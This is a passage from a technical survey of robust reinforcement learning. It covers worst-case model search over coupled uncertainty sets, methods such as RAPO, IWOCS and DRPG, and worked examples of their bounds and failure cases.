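The next states come from an ensemble of deterministic simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass or friction, because repeated draws from one deterministic simulator are all the same. RAPO also weights the simulators. It scores each by the average value of the next states it produces, then shifts weight exponentially towards simulators with low scores, within a second KL limit.

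In each round, the policy first collects episodes in the nominal simulator. RAPO then uses the ensemble to compute pessimistic targets for the critic and updates the policy with PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm. Finally, it reweights the ensemble. Unlike EWoK's agent, which experiences the bad transitions that EWoK selects, RAPO's agent experiences nominal transitions and learns about bad outcomes through the critic. It may therefore get little practice at recovering from states it would reach only under an adverse model.

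Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on Walker2d, another two-legged robot, scaling its mass, inertia, friction or motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO performed about as well as plain PPO. Outside it, RAPO had higher returns than RARL, PPO with or without domain randomisation, and EPOpt, which trains on the worst-performing part of an ensemble.

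They also trained a simulated quadrotor to move a payload, hanging from a flexible cable, along a set path. The payload weighed at most 0.25 kg in training and 0.5 kg in the harder test, where the cable was also at least twice as long and the random disturbances could be twice as strong. The tracking errors include only episodes without a crash:

| Method | Crashes in harder test | Error in harder test (cm) | Error in training conditions (cm) |
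|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's lower error is the stronger result, since leaving out crashes probably understates the error of the methods that crashed more. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they are based on 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

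Removing either AdvNet or the simulator weights made the policy less robust, and removing both had the largest effect. The version without AdvNet solved for the temperature directly but stopped after a limited number of iterations, so its lower robustness may come more from stopping early than from lacking the network. Larger ensembles helped up to a point. On Ant, a four-legged robot, increasing the number of simulators from 4 to 16 raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.62, but using 32 brought no further gain.

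RAPO is closer to joint training than EWoK is. In every round, the temperatures, simulator weights and policy change in response to a critic that is still learning, and the pessimistic targets are part of the policy-training code. Unlike RARL, RAPO does not need a second agent that learns by trial and error how to do harm. Given the critic's values, each KL problem has a single unknown, and a simple search can find its best value.

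## Finding the worst model when uncertainties are coupled

With a coupled uncertainty set, the worst model cannot be found by solving a separate small problem for each state-action pair, because a parameter value that hurts the policy in one state may help it in another. Finding the worst model is then NP-hard in general, even for a fixed policy. Some coupled sets have enough structure to allow a faster method, but for a typical robot simulator the designer has to test parameter values and may miss the worst one.

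### A flight out and back

Suppose a drone must fly to a site and back in a steady wind, which helps it on one leg and hinders it on the other. A single parameter $t$, between 0.1 and 0.8, describes the wind. The drone completes the first leg with probability $t$ and the second with probability $1-t$, and it earns a reward of 1 if it completes both. Without discounting, its fixed policy has return $t(1-t)$.

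This return peaks at 0.25 for $t=0.5$ and falls towards both ends of the range. The worst return is 0.09, at $t=0.1$. But a gradient search that starts anywhere above $t=0.5$, for example at $t=0.6$, follows the falling return to $t=0.8$ and stops there with a return of 0.16.

Restarting from random points solves this small problem, since five random starts all fall above 0.5 only 1.4% of the time. Restarts become much less reliable with more parameters. If the drone makes ten such trips in ten unrelated winds and is scored on the number of trips it completes, the score has 1,024 local minima, and a random start leads to the true worst case only 0.4% of the time.

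Treating the two legs as independent removes the local minima but changes the worst-case return. The adversary can then choose 0.1 for the first leg and 0.2 for the second, which gives a return of 0.02, even though no single wind can produce both values. A designer who relied on the 0.02 would reject this flight in favour of a route that guarantees 0.05, although the flight guarantees 0.09.

The robust Bellman equation makes this mistake. It assigns the halfway point a value of 0.2, which requires $t=0.8$, and then multiplies by the worst-case value for the first leg, which requires $t=0.1$. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that such equations typically fail for coupled uncertainty sets.

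### Why evaluating one policy can be NP-hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that finding a fixed policy's worst return is NP-hard for general coupled sets, even convex ones. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) restate the proof in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a set of linear constraints and keep the total cost below a limit. Each choice becomes a parameter between 0 and 1 that affects the transition probabilities, and the constraints on the choices become constraints on the uncertainty set. The process has only one action, so the difficulty comes entirely from the worst-case search.

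The adversary could evade the yes-or-no requirement by choosing fractions, so the construction includes a very large reward that makes fractions unattractive. The drone example suggests how such a reward can work. If a path gives a reward of $M$ only when two transitions with probabilities $\xi$ and $1-\xi$ both occur, it adds $M\xi(1-\xi)$ to the return, which is zero when $\xi$ is 0 or 1 and large in between.

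For example, suppose a museum must have a guard at one end or the other of every corridor, and its director wants as few guards as possible. Let $\xi_j=1$ mean that there is a guard at junction $j$. Each corridor between junctions $i$ and $j$ then adds the constraint $\xi_i+\xi_j\ge 1$. A simple process can have the return

$$\sum_j \xi_j+M\sum_j \xi_j(1-\xi_j),$$

apart from a constant factor. With three junctions and a corridor between each pair, setting every $\xi_j$ to 1/2 satisfies the constraints with a total of 1.5 guards. If $M=10$, however, the three halves give a return of 9, while two whole guards give 2, which is the minimum. An algorithm that always found the worst model could therefore find the smallest number of guards for any museum, which is an NP-hard problem.

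Grand-Clément gives another proof, based on round trips through a network. The only reward is 1 for each visit to the starting state, so the adversary tries to delay each revisit. The uncertainty set allows moves only along the network's links and requires the probabilities of entering each state to add up to 1, as the probabilities of leaving it always do. The second requirement couples the states. With $n$ states, the discounted return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the worst-case return equals this bound exactly when some route visits every state once before coming back to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

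By contrast, finding the best policy for a known model is easy, even though the formula for the return treats the policy and the model in much the same way. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to the sets being searched. The set of policies is rectangular, unlike a coupled set of models, because a policy can choose its action in each state independently of its choices in other states.

These proofs concern coupled sets in general, and we can conclude little from them about any particular set. The museum problem needs a parameter for every junction and a constraint for every corridor. By contrast, a robot of unknown mass has one uncertain parameter, however many states its simulator has, so a designer can look for the worst case by testing a hundred masses.

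### Coupled sets with a faster search

Sometimes a few shared causes account for all the uncertainty. In what Grand-Clément calls an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same $r$ distributions, called factors. The mixing weights are known, and each factor can vary independently of the others. For a patient, one factor might describe next month's health if the treatment works and another if it fails. The patient's current health and the chosen drug would then determine the weights.

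If the rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst version of a factor is the one with the lowest expected next-state value. This version is the same for every state and action that uses the factor, so each sweep needs only one minimisation per factor. A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and two factors therefore needs two minimisations per sweep instead of 10,000. Grand-Clément proves that the worst return is the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains the coupled one, so the coupling does not restrict the adversary in this case.

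If the rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. The earlier two-state example has one factor and a reward of 1 for staying in the same state. Sending the process to the first state yields no reward if the process is in the second state, but yields 1 if it is already in the first.

Another tractable kind of uncertainty set limits how often the adversary can depart from the nominal model, for instance to three times per episode. The designer can add the number of departures so far to the state. This turns 1,000 states into 4,000, and the search can then treat each one separately. The approach suits occasional faults better than a constant error in a robot's mass. It also assumes that the policy knows how many departures have occurred. Grand-Clément describes this as a significant change from the usual problem, where the policy observes only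 states and actions.

### Splitting a shared error budget

Kumar and colleagues study sets that limit the total error across all state-action pairs. For the usual Euclidean distance, the set contains every model $P$ with

$$\sum_{s,a}\big\|P_{s,a}-\bar P_{s,a}\big\|_2^2\le\beta^2,$$

where $\bar P$ is the nominal model and $\beta$ the radius. The set is a ball, and it is coupled because a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. The smallest rectangular set around it would allow the largest error everywhere at once. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only 0.25% of the cube around it, so most of the cube consists of such combinations.

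A ball is a union of rectangular sets. Once the adversary fixes how much error $b_{s,a}$ to allow for each state-action pair, with $\sum b_{s,a}^2\le\beta^2$, its choices for the separate pairs are independent. With two pairs and $\beta=0.1$, it can allow the whole 0.1 on one pair or about 0.07 on each. The search therefore has to find the worst way to split the allowed error among the pairs.

For each split, the worst model has the form

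$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\bar P(s'\mid s,a)-b_{s,a}\,k(s').$$

The vector $k$ determines which next states lose probability and which gain it. This pattern is the same for every state-action pair, and only the amount differs. With 128 states and 8 actions, the search therefore has 1,152 unknowns instead of 131,072 transition probabilities.

Kumar and colleagues find the worst return by bisection. They guess how far the return can fall below its nominal value, then test whether some combination of $b$ and $k$ makes it fall further. If so, they raise the guess, and otherwise they lower it. If the largest possible fall is between 0 and 100, twenty tests narrow it down to within 0.0001.

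Each test, however, is an optimisation problem that can have several local maxima. For the Euclidean case, they solve it approximately with eigenvectors, in time proportional to $S^3A^3$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. They prove fast convergence in the number of tests, assuming each is solved exactly. An approximate solution can understate the largest fall but cannot overstate it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

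They also argue that the earlier NP-hardness proof does not apply to these balls, because it needs many separate constraints and a ball has only one. This does not prove that the problem is easy, since another proof of hardness might still apply.

In their experiments, with the same computing time for every method, bisection found much worse models than random sampling did. A standard local optimiser searching over $b$ and $k$ did slightly better than bisection on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution, and they consider bisection more reliable.

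The method also requires a radius small enough that every model in the ball has valid probabilities. If a transition has zero nominal probability, any ball around the nominal model includes models in which that probability is negative. The condition therefore fails for most physical systems, because some transitions are impossible, such as a robot crossing a room in a single step. A ball also represents uncertainty about a mass poorly, because changing the mass moves the probabilities along one particular curve. Kumar and colleagues suggest covering other uncertainty sets with many small balls, but warn that the number needed may be prohibitive.

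In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) construct a coupled set from a single recorded sequence of states and actions. They evaluate a policy on this set using Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient method mentioned earlier. In the drone example, enough noise could carry the search from $t=0.8$ back over the peak at 0.5 and down to 0.1. The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, but they report that it remains effective in practice.

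### Trying simulator parameters on a grid

Deep reinforcement learning usually works with a simulator that has a few uncertain settings, such as mass, friction and motor strength. The search for the worst model then runs over these settings instead of the transition probabilities. Zouitine and colleagues expect the return to have many local minima, so they recommend methods that handle irregular functions. Their gridworld had only 25 wind strengths, so they could try them all.

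When the parameters are continuous, a designer can test a grid of values. Ten values per parameter give 1,000 models for three parameters and 10 billion for ten. Grid search needs no gradients and cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and the tests can run in parallel.

A grid search can still miss a minimum that lies between two grid points. Ten evenly spaced masses from 8 to 12 kilograms include 8.89 and 9.33 but nothing in between. If the robot's frame vibrates violently only between 9.1 and 9.3 kilograms, no test will detect it. The designer can bound the error only if they know how fast the return can change with mass. If it changes by at most 20 per kilogram, the worst return on this grid is at most about 4.4 above the true worst, because every mass in the range is within about 0.22 kilograms of a grid point.

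If the return consistently rises or falls with each parameter, testing every combination of the ranges' endpoints is enough to find the worst model, which takes 1,024 models for ten parameters. This assumption also fails for the vibrating robot.

### CMA-ES

Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) concentrates its tests where earlier ones gave low returns. It draws parameter values from a normal distribution and adjusts that distribution in rounds called generations. One generation works as follows:

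1. Draw a batch of models from the current distribution. A common default is ten models for ten parameters.
2. Estimate the fixed policy's return under each model and rank the models from lowest to highest.
3. Move the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the lowest-ranked half.
4. Stretch the distribution in the directions that led to low returns. If heavy robots on slippery floors do badly, the next batch will contain more combinations of high mass and low friction.
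5. Widen or narrow the whole distribution, depending on whether recent moves of the centre have kept going in the same direction.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the returns, so the simulator does not have to supply gradients. With ten parameters, a hundred generations test about 1,000 models, far fewer than a grid would.

However, the distribution usually settles around a single minimum, which may be the wrong one. Suppose CMA-ES starts at $t=0.5$ in the drone example and draws 0.36, 0.44, 0.49, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.66. The three lowest returns come from 0.66, 0.36 and 0.61. With equal weights, the new centre is 0.54, on the side that slopes down towards the wrong minimum at 0.8. A wider starting distribution or several independent runs make this less likely, but neither helps much if the worst region is so narrow that no draw falls inside it.

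### Bayesian optimisation

When each test takes a long time, it can be worth spending more computation on choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the returns measured so far. The model predicts the return for every untested parameter value, with a margin of uncertainty. The method then tests the value whose return could plausibly be lowest, even if its predicted return is not the lowest.

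Suppose the model predicts a return of 75 with a standard deviation of 8 for a 9-kilogram robot, and a return of 85 with a standard deviation of 20 for an 11-kilogram robot. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 59 for the lighter robot and 45 for the heavier one, so a search that tests the lowest value next would choose 11 kilograms. The result also changes the predictions for similar masses.

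This can work with a few dozen tests if there are few parameters and the return changes smoothly. It becomes harder with many parameters, because most of the range is far from any test. The margins also depend on how smooth the statistical model assumes the return to be. If it assumes that masses 0.4 kilograms apart give nearly the same return, then after good results at 8.89 and 9.33 kilograms the margin at 9.2 will be narrow, and the search may never test the mass at which the robot vibrates.

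### Gradients through a critic

A critic that takes the simulator's parameters as input, like the one in M2TD3, can replace many of the simulations. The designer runs the fixed policy under a wide range of parameter values and trains the critic on the results. The search can then follow the critic's gradient towards parameters with lower predicted returns. Each step needs only a neural network calculation, so this method scales to many parameters better than a grid search.

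The search can still end in a local minimum, and errors in the critic can also mislead it. If the critic wrongly predicts a very low return for some parameters, the gradient may lead the search to them. If the training data contain few examples from the region that is actually dangerous, the critic may predict good returns there and steer the search away. New rollouts under the chosen parameters can expose a prediction that was too low, but not an error in a region the search never visited.

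The choice of states also matters. To find the worst return over a whole episode, the search should minimise the critic's prediction for the starting state, because averaging over stored states can give a different answer even when the critic is perfect. In the drone example, the value is $t(1-t)$ at the start and $1-t$ at the halfway point. If the stored data contain both states equally often, their average is $(1-t^2)/2$, which is lowest at $t=0.8$, so the search ends at the wrong wind wherever it begins.

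### Failures that rollouts rarely show

All these methods rely on rollouts, to measure returns directly or to train the critic. Rollouts can give poor estimates of a model's expected return when the main danger is a rare accident. Suppose a policy crashes in one episode out of 1,000, and a crash lowers the return by 10,000. The crashes lower the expected return by 10, but a set of 100 rollouts will contain no crash about 90% of the time. The designer needs about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Doing this for each of 1,000 models takes 3 million rollouts.

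If the designer knows what causes the crashes, the simulator can produce the cause more often. Suppose only a violent gust makes the robot crash, and such gusts occur in one episode out of 1,000. The designer can simulate a gust in half of the episodes and multiply the return of each by 0.002, the ratio of the true frequency to the simulated one. The returns of episodes without a gust are multiplied by 1.998. This method, called importance sampling, gives the correct expected return and produces a crash within a few rollouts. It doesn't help find failures whose causes nobody thought to simulate more often.

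In a decoupled method, it is also sensible to start each new search from the models under which earlier candidate policies failed, though a new policy may fail for quite different reasons.

### The lowest of many noisy estimates

Noise also biases the reported worst return downwards, even without rare accidents, because the search picks the lowest estimate. Suppose 100 models are equally bad and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the lowest estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the true return. If the true return is 100 and the standard error is 10, the reported worst return averages about 75. With 1,000 models, the gap grows to about 3.2 standard errors.

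Li and colleagues discuss the same effect in policy optimisation, where it is called the optimiser's curse. The highest of many estimated returns is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. The worst-case search selects the lowest estimate instead, which is too low on average, so the policy looks worse than it is.

The designer can correct the reported number by running new rollouts under the chosen model and ignoring the old ones. For the 100 equal models, the new estimate averages 100. But this correction does not help the search pick the right model. If 99 models have a return of 100, one has a return of 85, and each estimate has a standard error of 10, the worst model gets the lowest estimate only about 18% of the time. Four times as many rollouts halve the standard error and raise this to about 68%.

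Using the same random events for every model can make the comparison more accurate without extra rollouts. If each robot meets the same sequence of gusts, an unusually windy sample lowers all the estimates, so it has less effect on their ranking. This works best when the models respond to the gusts in similar ways.

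## How accurate the worst-case search has to be

A decoupled method runs the worst-case search and policy optimisation separately, but errors in one still affect the other. The policy trains only on models the search has found, and the search result determines when training stops.

A policy's guaranteed return is its lowest return over the uncertainty set. Its return under any single model in the set is at least this high, so every model tested gives an upper bound on the guarantee. Testing more models can lower this bound but never raise it. Apart from sampling noise, a search that misses the worst model can therefore only make the policy look safer than it is.

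Errors in policy optimisation have the opposite effect. A policy's return under a fixed model is a lower bound on the best return possible under that model, so incomplete training makes the best return look too low.

### What the stopping test certifies

IWOCS stops when the return the search finds for the candidate policy is within a tolerance $e$ of the highest stored value in the starting state. Zouitine and colleagues say that an exact match means the policy is robust. Their proof that stored values never fall below the robust ones also gives a bound for an inexact match, if the set is rectangular and closed.

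Let $V^*$ be the robust value, $G$ the candidate's guaranteed return, $F$ the return that the search reports and $U$ the highest stored value. Suppose that $F$ exceeds $G$ by at most $d$, and that no Q-function is too low by more than $h$. In a closed rectangular set, some deterministic policy attains $V^*$, so the best first action is worth $V^*$ and its stored value is at least $V^*-h$. Therefore $U\ge V^*-h$, and if the test passes,

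$$G\;\ge\;F-d\;\ge\;U-e-d\;\ge\;V^*-h-e-d.$$

The returned policy's value is within $e+d+h$ of the robust value. With a tolerance of 0.05, a search error of 0.02 and a Q-function error of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.08.

The designer chooses the tolerance $e$ but usually does not know the search error $d$. In the two-action example, IWOCS at one point stores 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, which makes B the candidate. Suppose the search tries only mild models and reports a worst case of 0.78 for B, when the true worst case is 0.2. The reported value is within 0.05 of the stored 0.8, so IWOCS stops and returns B with an apparent guarantee of 0.78, although A would have guaranteed 0.5 and B guarantees only 0.2. The search error is 0.58, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.63, which is too large to guarantee anything useful here. Tightening the tolerance to 0.03 would not prevent the false stop, because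 the reported and stored values differ by only 0.02.

An exact search does not protect against Q-values that are too low. If poor training left A with a stored value of 0.15 instead of 0.5, the candidate would be B, whose stored value of 0.2 is correct. The search would confirm the 0.2 and IWOCS would stop, again losing 0.3. Q-values that are too high are less dangerous because they make the test harder to pass.

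### Why the bound fails for randomised policies

The derivation assumes that the value of the best first action equals the robust value. This is false when the robust policy has to randomise, as it often does for coupled sets. In the earlier example, each of the two actions earns a reward in only one model, so both stored values fall to 0, although choosing between the actions by coin toss guarantees 0.5. An exact search also returns 0 for the candidate, so the test passes with $e$, $d$ and $h$ all equal to zero.

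The test can avoid this false stop by using the lowest of the stored models' best returns as $U$, since this is an upper bound on the robust value for any uncertainty set. The same derivation then gives $e+d+h$ for coupled sets too. In the coin-toss example, $U$ becomes 1, so the test correctly fails. But it will keep failing, because no policy can guarantee more than 0.5.

### Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient

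IWOCS solves a whole MDP between searches. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, developed a method that takes only one small policy step between searches and specifies how accurate each search must be. They call it Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient (DRPG). Step $t$ works as follows:

1. Hold the policy $\pi_t$ fixed and find a model $P_t$ whose return is within $\epsilon_t$ of the worst.
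2. Hold $P_t$ fixed and move the policy a small distance along the gradient of its return under that model. If the result is not a valid set of action probabilities, replace it with the nearest one that is.
3. Reduce the tolerance, so that $\epsilon_{t+1}$ is at most $\gamma\,\epsilon_t$.

After the last step, DRPG outputs the policy with the highest estimated worst-case return. The gradient in step 2 is the same as for an ordinary MDP. Zouitine and colleagues point out that DRPG works only with policy-based methods, whereas IWOCS can use any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

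Wang and colleagues shrink the tolerance at each step because exact searches at every step would take too much computation, but inexact searches can make the policy oscillate. If the tolerance starts at 1 and is multiplied by $\gamma=0.9$ at each step, it falls below 0.01 after 44 steps.

The two-action example shows how the search tolerance $\epsilon$ affects the policy. Suppose the policy takes B with probability $y$ and A otherwise. Its worst model is (0.5, 0.2), but the search may output any model $(0.5,p_B)$ that gives a return within $\epsilon$ of the worst case, which means $y(p_B-0.2)\le\epsilon$. Whenever this $p_B$ is above 0.5, the gradient step makes B more likely. With a tolerance of 0.07, this can continue until $y$ is about 0.23. The policy's worst-case return is then 0.43, which is 0.07 below the robust value, so the loss equals the tolerance, apart from a possible overshoot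 of one step. Reducing the tolerance brings the policy back towards A.

### The convergence theorem

The guaranteed return is hard to optimise by gradient because its slope can change abruptly where the worst-case model changes. In the coin-toss example, a policy that takes the first action with probability $x$ guarantees a return equal to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The slope drops from 1 to −1 at $x=1/2$, where the guaranteed return is highest.

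Wang and colleagues therefore analyse a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope. Writing $G(\pi)$ for the guaranteed return of policy $\pi$, the envelope is

$$G_\ell(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\big\{G(\pi')-\ell\,\|\pi-\pi'\|^2\big\},$$

where $\ell$ is large enough to make this function smooth. They argue that a policy where the envelope is almost flat must be close to robust, and that DRPG reaches such a policy. According to their theorem, it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the robust value in a number of steps of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps. They call this guarantee conservative. For 10 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a uniform start, the formula can require about $10^{26}$ steps to get within 1 of the robust value, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 10.

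The proof uses only the sum of the tolerances over all $T$ steps, so the tolerance does not have to shrink geometrically. The sum can grow as fast as $\sqrt T$ without changing the rate, so a constant tolerance of $1/\sqrt T$ would also work, which is 0.01 for 10,000 steps. The published schedule, starting from 1 with $\gamma=0.9$, after 350 steps falls below $10^{-16}$, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. A constant tolerance that does not depend on $T$ would leave a permanent error, which in this analysis is proportional to the square root of the tolerance.

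The theorem's proof shows that at least one policy from the run is nearly robust, but DRPG may not return that policy. It picks the policy with the highest estimate, and estimates from early, coarse searches can be far too high. For example, if the first search allows an error of 0.6, it may give an estimate of 0.78 for B. If a later, accurate search gives 0.5 for A, DRPG returns B. The returned policy can be worse than the theorem's bound by up to the tolerance of its own search. The designer can avoid this by repeating the worst-case search on the best few policies, with a small tolerance, before choosing one.

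### Experiments with DRPG

Wang and colleagues tested DRPG on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated MDPs with a chosen number of states, actions and possible next states. They used three problem sizes and 50 random instances of each set-up, and computed the correct answers by robust value iteration. DRPG's error fell to zero with more steps, both for rectangular sets and for sets with independence only between states. The method does much better than its theoretical bound guarantees, at least on problems small enough for robust value iteration to solve.

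In a second experiment, a retailer decides how much of a product to order without knowing demand precisely. The search adjusted a few parameters instead of every transition probability. These parameters reweight the nominal next-state probabilities exponentially, much as the KL adversary does. DRPG's policies had a much lower worst-case cost than those from an ordinary policy gradient at both step sizes tried. The paper's accuracy guarantee for the search does not cover this version, because some of the parameters apply to all state-action pairs at once, which couples the uncertainty. The comparison also provides little evidence about the tolerance schedule, since the ordinary policy gradient does no worst-case search.

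### An exact search can still leave the wrong policy

Wang and colleagues claim that DRPG also converges to the best policy for coupled sets if the search is accurate enough. A small example with two states, each with actions $a$ and $b$, contradicts this. In the first model, $a$ leads to the other state without reward, while $b$ ends the episode with a reward of 1. In the second model, the two actions are swapped. The process is equally likely to start in either state, and $\gamma=0.5$.

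Taking $a$ in one state and $b$ in the other earns 0.75 on average under both models. If DRPG starts from a policy that tosses a coin in each state, it starts at 0.667. The two states are mirror images, so every gradient step changes the probability of $a$ by the same amount in both. A policy with the same probabilities in both states cannot guarantee more than 0.667, so DRPG never improves, even with an exact search. Rounding errors might eventually break the symmetry, but Li's examples, mentioned earlier, have local optima that small disturbances would not necessarily be enough to escape.

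The printed proof has a related flaw. One step replaces a factor with a larger one to get an upper bound, but the factor multiplies a negative quantity, so the result gets smaller.

*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRPG's successor, Double-Loop Robust Policy Mirror Descent (DRPMD). DRPMD keeps the tolerance rule but allows other ways of measuring how far the policy moves. With squared distance, it reduces to DRPG. With KL divergence, it multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If actions A and B start at 50% each and have Q-values of 0.5 and 0.2, a step with $\alpha=1$ raises A's probability to 57%.

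The preprint claims a rate of order $\varepsilon^{-1}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-4}$. When the searches are exact and the uncertainty set is independent between states, it claims that a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. Both results require the step size to grow quickly, by a factor of at least ten at each step when $\gamma=0.9$.

With squared distance, such large steps bring back the cycle between A and B. Suppose the policy always takes A and the search returns (0.5, 0.9), which is one of A's worst models. If the step size is at least 5, one update moves the policy entirely to B. The search may then return (0.9, 0.2), and the next update moves the policy back to A. Every second policy therefore guarantees only 0.2, even though the searches are exact and the set is rectangular. So the claim that the error shrinks cannot hold for every exact search.

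DRPG's small steps avoid this cycle. With a step size of 0.1, the first update gives B a probability of only 2%. Because the policy now takes B occasionally, an exact search has to return $p_B=0.2$, and the next two updates bring the policy back to A. The guaranteed return never falls below 0.494. A method with large steps could also avoid the cycle if its search returned the worst distributions even for actions that the policy never takes.

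The proof of the $1/\varepsilon$ rate relies on an inequality that fails whenever the policy changes. The right-hand side is always zero, because action probabilities sum to 1, but the left-hand side is negative at every such step. The rate is therefore best treated as unproven. The same preprint reports that another group obtained the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate with a similar double loop for uncertainty sets that are independent between states, which gives that slower rate some independent support. It also describes a method by Lin and colleagues that has a global guarantee for these sets without an inner search loop, so a global guarantee does not require separating the two optimisations.

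### The computation hidden inside each step

Kumar and colleagues point out that the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate assumes access to the worst model at every step. The rate counts policy updates but not the computation inside each search. A fuller count has to include both, and each search takes more computation as the tolerance shrinks.

Suppose a run uses the constant tolerance of $1/\sqrt T$. Halving the final error then takes 16 times as many policy updates and a tolerance four times smaller. How much the total grows depends on the search method:

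| Search method | Steps to reach tolerance $c$ | Growth in total steps when the final error halves |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on the transition probabilities, from the DRPG paper | order $1/c^2$ | 256 times |
| Mirror ascent, from the DRPMD preprint | order $1/c$ | 64 times |
| Value iteration on the adversary's decision process | order $\log(1/c)$ | slightly more than 16 times |

The guarantees for all three methods require independence at least between states. Kumar and colleagues study coupled balls, for which their bisection needs only two more tests when the tolerance is four times smaller. However, each test is itself a difficult optimisation, so the small number of tests does not bound the running time.

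The published schedule adds a lot of work. It shrinks the tolerance by a factor of $\gamma$ per policy update, and value iteration reduces its error by the same factor per sweep. If each search starts afresh, it therefore needs one more sweep than the previous search, which adds up to about 50 million sweeps over 10,000 updates. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an initial error of 10, a constant tolerance of 0.01 needs 66 sweeps per search, or 660,000 in total. Starting each search from the previous values would reduce both totals.

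### When a coarse search is enough

Most searches in IWOCS do not have to find the worst model. A search can end once it finds any model that gives the candidate a return more than $e$ below the stored value, because the stopping test should then fail. Accuracy becomes essential when the search finds no such model, because IWOCS stops only in that case.

A coarse search can still lead to extra training. When B is the candidate with a stored value of 0.8, finding the model (0.9, 0.6) is enough to reject it. Training on this model lowers B's stored value only to 0.6, still above A's 0.5, so B remains the candidate and IWOCS needs another round. Finding $p_B=0.2$ the first time would have avoided that round. If a training run takes a day and a thorough search takes an hour, the more accurate search is worth it from the start. If the simulator is slow and training is quick, it may not be.

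For DRPG, early errors matter less because later steps can correct them. The DRPMD preprint reports that loosening the early searches speeds up the algorithm considerably. The final policy still needs an accurate search, whichever method produced it.

### A lower bound from a larger set

More testing can lower the upper bound on a policy's guaranteed return, but it can't provide a lower bound. The designer needs both bounds to know how much the search might have missed. A larger uncertainty set can provide the lower bound. If a rectangular set contains the coupled set, the policy's lowest return on the rectangular set is no higher than its lowest return on the coupled set. Value iteration can compute this lower bound without getting stuck in a local minimum.

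The drone that flies out and back has return $t(1-t)$, with $t$ between 0.1 and 0.8. The gradient search that stopped at the wrong minimum gives an upper bound of 0.16 on the worst-case return, and treating the two legs as independent gives a lower bound of $0.1\times0.2=0.02$. The other route guarantees 0.05, which lies between these bounds, so they don't determine which route is better.

Splitting the range of winds narrows the bracket. Treating the legs as independent gives a lower bound of $0.1\times0.55=0.055$ for $t$ between 0.1 and 0.45, and $0.45\times0.2=0.09$ for $t$ between 0.45 and 0.8. These ranges cover every possible wind, so the flight guarantees at least 0.055 and is the better choice. Testing the endpoint $t=0.1$ lowers the upper bound to 0.09. No wind in the second range can give less than that, so the designer only has to keep splitting the first. Halving the first range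 raises the lower bound to 0.0725, and halving its lower half raises it to about 0.081.

The bracket also replaces the unknown $d$ in the stopping test with the distance between the upper and lower bounds, which the designer can calculate. In the two-action example the set is already rectangular, so the lower bound for B is exactly 0.2. A reported return of 0.78 would leave a gap of 0.58, making the false stop obvious.

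How well bracketing works depends on how much the larger set adds. The rectangular set around a coupled ball is many times larger than the ball, but it overstates the possible fall in return by a smaller factor. If $n$ pairs matter equally and the radius is small, that factor is about $\sqrt n$, or 10 for 100 pairs. Splitting the set reduces the excess, but halving the range of each of ten parameters gives 1,024 pieces. Bracketing is therefore most practical with few parameters, or when a rough bracket is enough to settle a decision, as it was for the drone.

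## A deep-learning implementation and its measured results

The version of IWOCS described so far stores a value for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot whose positions, speeds and motor commands vary continuously. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson therefore built a second version from neural networks. On simulated robots, its worst-case score averaged about twice that of M2TD3, the joint-training method whose critic takes the simulator's parameters as input. The worst-case search cannot account for all of this gain, because on one task it did not change the score.

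### Replacing the table with neural networks

Deep IWOCS keeps the same loop of ordinary training and worst-case search. It trains policies with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which rewards a policy for acting randomly as well as for earning a high return.

The randomness bonus helps SAC explore, but it makes critics from different models hard to compare. Suppose an action leads to a return of 100 on a slippery floor and 110 on a firm one, and the bonus adds 30 and 5 respectively. SAC's critics would give 130 and 115, so taking their minimum would wrongly select the firm floor as the worse case. Deep IWOCS therefore trains a separate critic without the bonus for each model.

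Critics are also unreliable in unfamiliar situations. A robot that has learned to run on a firm floor rarely slides sideways, so its critic has little data for estimating the value of sliding. Taking the minimum over several critics makes errors in these estimates more harmful, because it selects the lowest estimate. If ten critics should all give the same value but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, their minimum is about 15 too low on average.

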